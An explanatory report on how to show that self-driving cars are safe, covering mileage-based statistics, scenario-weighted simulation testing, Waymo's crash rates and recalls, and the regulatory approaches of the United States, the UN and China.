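Serious crashes are so rare that a short test would reveal little about them, even in a simulator that reproduced the road perfectly. Suppose an agent completes 50 simulated trips without a crash. If the trips are independent and the chance of a crash on each is p, the probability of 50 clean trips is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only crash rates above 5.8 per cent per trip. At that rate, a person who took 500 trips a year would have about 29 crashes.

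As a rule of thumb, after n trips without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3/n per trip. World Engine's retrained agent drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without human help, so by the same rule it could still need help as often as every 67 kilometres on average.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. If the cars never fail during the test, the number of miles needed is

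n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F),

where C is the confidence required and F is the human failure rate per mile. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so at 95 per cent confidence the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

That requirement assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent, and that 96 people would die in that time.

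The result is much the same with current figures. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a test of 272 million miles. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. A lower human death rate requires a longer test, so this gives 303 million miles.

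Testing safety on less serious outcomes takes far less driving. At the human rates Kalra and Paddock used, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

These calculations leave out anything known about the car before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The test matters for how much it adds to that confidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either half the human rate or twice it. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who had thought the two equally likely should be 84 per cent sure that the car has the lower rate. Someone who began 90 per cent sure should be 98 per cent sure, and someone who began 10 per cent sure should be 36 per cent sure. Much therefore depends on the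 evidence collected before the car goes on the road, and most developers get a large part of it from simulation.

### Weighting dangerous scenarios by how often they occur

Most miles are uneventful, so simulating them at random wastes effort. Scenario-based testing concentrates on situations that could go wrong. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces the approach to the PEGASUS project and distinguishes four levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a pedestrian crossing while the car turns right. An abstract scenario states this formally enough for a computer to use, a logical scenario adds ranges for quantities such as walking speed, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that the simulator can run it.

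To get from scenarios to a crash rate, testers can add up

crashes per mile = Σ f_i × p_i,

where f_i is how often scenario i occurs per mile of real driving and p_i is the chance that the agent crashes in it. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles, and the agent hits them one time in 1,000, this scenario contributes one crash every 10 million miles. Confirming on the road that the rate is no higher would take about 30 million miles without such a crash. In a simulator, 3,000 clean runs of the scenario would do.

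That saving depends on three assumptions. The list of scenarios has to be complete, because the sum leaves out any danger that nobody thought of. The frequencies also have to be right, and recordings of human driving may not supply them, because the agent's behaviour affects which scenarios it meets. A car that leaves large gaps, for example, will have more drivers cutting in front of it. And the chance of a crash in the simulator has to equal the chance on the road, which the reality gap makes doubtful.

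Testers also choose the details of each scenario, such as when a pedestrian steps out. They usually favour dangerous values and have to correct for this afterwards. Suppose they assume that pedestrians step out at the last moment in 1 per cent of real crossings, but include such pedestrians in 500 of 1,000 runs. The agent hits 40 of these pedestrians and nobody else, so the raw crash rate is 4 per cent. It hit 8 per cent of the pedestrians who stepped out late, so the estimate for real crossings is 8 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.08 per cent. If the true share of last-moment crossings is 3 per cent, the estimate should be three times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

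Scenarios can also come from crashes that human drivers have had. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is a weak test of skill, because a car that stops at red lights avoids any crash that began with someone running one. The second is a better test, but it assumes that the other driver would have done the same thing however the software responded. Reconstructions also leave out crashes that only a driverless car would cause, such as one that follows an emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there.

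Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, modelled the chance of failure per scenario and found that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better. They also argue that the field has not settled when to stop testing or how to estimate the remaining risk.

### Rerunning simulated failures on a test track

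One way to check the simulated crash chances is to repeat the same scenarios with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first built a virtual copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

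A program drew values for these numbers, ran each case in the simulator and calculated the margin by which the car met or broke a formal safety rule. The researchers picked typical safe and unsafe cases and reran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the track runs based on safe simulations, 93.3 per cent were safe and none ended in a collision.

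The simulator was therefore good at finding cases worth testing. A case that was unsafe in simulation was about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as one that was safe in simulation. But five out of eight is a small sample, compatible with a true share anywhere from 24 to 91 per cent, and all the runs involved one manoeuvre at one site. About one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, which is far too high an error rate to support a claim about events that happen once in millions of miles.

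The share of simulated cases that were unsafe also does not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic, because the program treated every value within its range as equally likely, and real pedestrians' hesitations are not evenly distributed.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' later tests with a small car were less encouraging. Some failures in their simulator did not recur on the real car, which also had failures that did not occur in the simulator. These tests did not directly repeat Fremont and colleagues' tests, but they suggest that the share of simulated failures that recur on a real car depends heavily on the agent and the simulator.

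### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most detailed public road record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
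|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo counts the crashes that federal rules require it to report, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Both sets of figures count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle count with a human crash count would make Waymo look worse than it is.

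People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its injury-crash figure for human drivers, assuming that 32 per cent of these crashes go unreported. The reduction in injury crashes is 82 per cent with this correction and would still be about 74 per cent without it.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, judging by the published percentages, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because such a small count can vary by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still large.

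Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the US average rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even zero deaths over that distance would only just be statistically meaningful. The national average also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

The comparison includes human drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data does allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

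The comparison also excludes freeways and does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The figures are Waymo's own, although other researchers can download the data behind them. A journal has published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

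The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the human figure, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals do not separate cases in which the Waymo hit the car in front from those in which it was hit from behind, so they cannot show whether sudden braking contributed.

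### Why the record does not favour one training method

Waymo's crash rate depends on many things besides training, including the company's choice of cars, sensors, cities and roads. A car can also request help from remote staff when its software is uncertain. The 271 million miles combine many software versions and more than one generation of hardware, and Waymo says that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare.

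Showing that a training method made driving safer would require two fleets that differ only in how their agents learned. Suppose one method leads to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's present rate, and a better one cuts this by a fifth. Each fleet would need to drive about 530 million miles, almost twice what Waymo has driven so far, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. To find out whether preference pairs work better than imitation, researchers will therefore have to rely for a long time on simulation and on more frequent events, such as hard braking or takeovers.

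The record doesn't apply to other agents either. It shows that a driverless service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where it operates, but not whether a good score on Bench2Drive or MetaDrive predicts a low crash rate.

### Recalls without crashes

Regulators have investigated Waymo despite its low crash rate. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), into cars that passed school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defects investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied.

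Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents, including two from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said all the affected cars had the new software.

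The school bus case is a harder test of pre-release checks than an unforeseen danger would be. Waymo says it evaluates every new software release against set criteria before using it. If NHTSA finds that the fix was inadequate, those checks missed failures in a scenario the company already knew about and had tried to correct.

Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The other followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports no collisions or injuries. In one case, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly on the hard shoulder.

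California nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The table of crash rates would not reflect any of this because it excludes freeways and events without contact, even though a car driving among road workers can be very dangerous long before it hits one.

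In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a crash injured a child in Santa Monica.

Tesla's cars are also under investigation. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining about 2.88 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving system over red-light violations and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). A year later the agency received a petition, summarised in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The attached evidence was three video links, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

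### Injuries and obstruction that crash rates leave out

A car can injure the people inside it without hitting anything. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites workplace-safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch, in which at least 24 test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles reported injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Zoox drivers said in July 2026 that their cars still braked violently for things that weren't there.

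Waymo's comparison would miss these injuries because it covers only miles without a human driver and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The 24 reports don't include mileage, so nobody can turn them into a rate or compare them with human driving. Braking for the children may have been the right decision despite the injury. Braking for nothing is clearly a fault, but any effect it had on the score in a simulator test based on collisions would be to raise it, because nobody in the simulated car gets hurt.

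Obstruction is another harm that crash rates don't measure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes cars standing at junctions with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

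Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the public reaction was out of proportion. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night with no crashes or injuries, while about 115 people die on American roads on an average day. That is a fair point about deaths, but the stoppage also exposed a weakness that tests of individual cars would not reveal. Each car's request for help was reasonable, and the problem arose only when many cars sent requests at once.

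### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argues that companies cannot scientifically prove that robotaxis are safe. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview published in October (肖, 2026), he responded to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He considers such figures meaningless unless the company relates them to real mileage and discloses the weather, roads and vehicle set-up in the tests.

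Sifakis's deeper objection is that the industry has no coverage criterion, meaning a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. With ordinary software, testers can measure what share of a program's branches their tests have run. A neural network has no equivalent measure, because it processes a child and a plastic bag with the same arithmetic, only on different numbers. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, which testers can check one by one, but says that combinations are harder to verify. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs, and variations in weather and traffic add more cases.

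Waymo's road record supports his doubts about accident-free simulated miles. At Waymo's current rate, 10 billion real miles would include about 6,700 injury crashes, many of them perhaps caused by other people. If a simulation had no accidents over that distance, either its traffic was unrealistically careful or the company counted only some of the accidents.

A safety claim can also rest on random sampling instead of coverage. If simulated trips were a random sample of real driving and the simulator were accurate, Kalra and Paddock's formula could use a crash-free record to put an upper limit on the likely crash rate, even if nobody had listed the dangers. Full coverage also doesn't prove that ordinary software is correct, because a branch can work for one value and fail for another. So Sifakis goes too far if he means that simulation without a coverage criterion is worthless. His demand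 that companies tie simulated miles to real ones is harder to dismiss, because the formula doesn't apply without that link.

Sifakis also has a stake in the debate because he has advised Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, since June 2026. Their joint research project breaks a robotaxi's task into smaller parts, starting with how cars stop for passengers, and checks simulated tests against tests with real cars.

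### What developers and regulators accept as evidence

Before Waymo releases new software, it compiles a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with test results as evidence. It does not base this argument on simulated mileage, and it later uses crash rates on the road to check whether the process worked. This partly answers Sifakis. A good road record is evidence that the process has worked so far, but Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria, and a record from surface streets could not establish that the same process works for freeways.

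Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect proof. It cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument depends on already being able to tell whether the cars are slightly safer, which takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to establish for deaths.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can examine the evidence afterwards. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's claim that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Sifakis complains that this system has no clear rules for how a company should prove safety.

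UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule on automated lane keeping, is more specific about simulation. It lets manufacturers use simulation to verify a system's safety, particularly in situations that are hard to stage on a track. They must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results agree with physical tests. These requirements address the accuracy of p_i in the weighted sum, but they don't cover how often each scenario occurs or whether the list of scenarios is complete.

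China is moving towards compulsory checks. In August 2026 it published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the automated system is driving. Sifakis expects the Chinese approach to slow development but to be an advantage in the long run.
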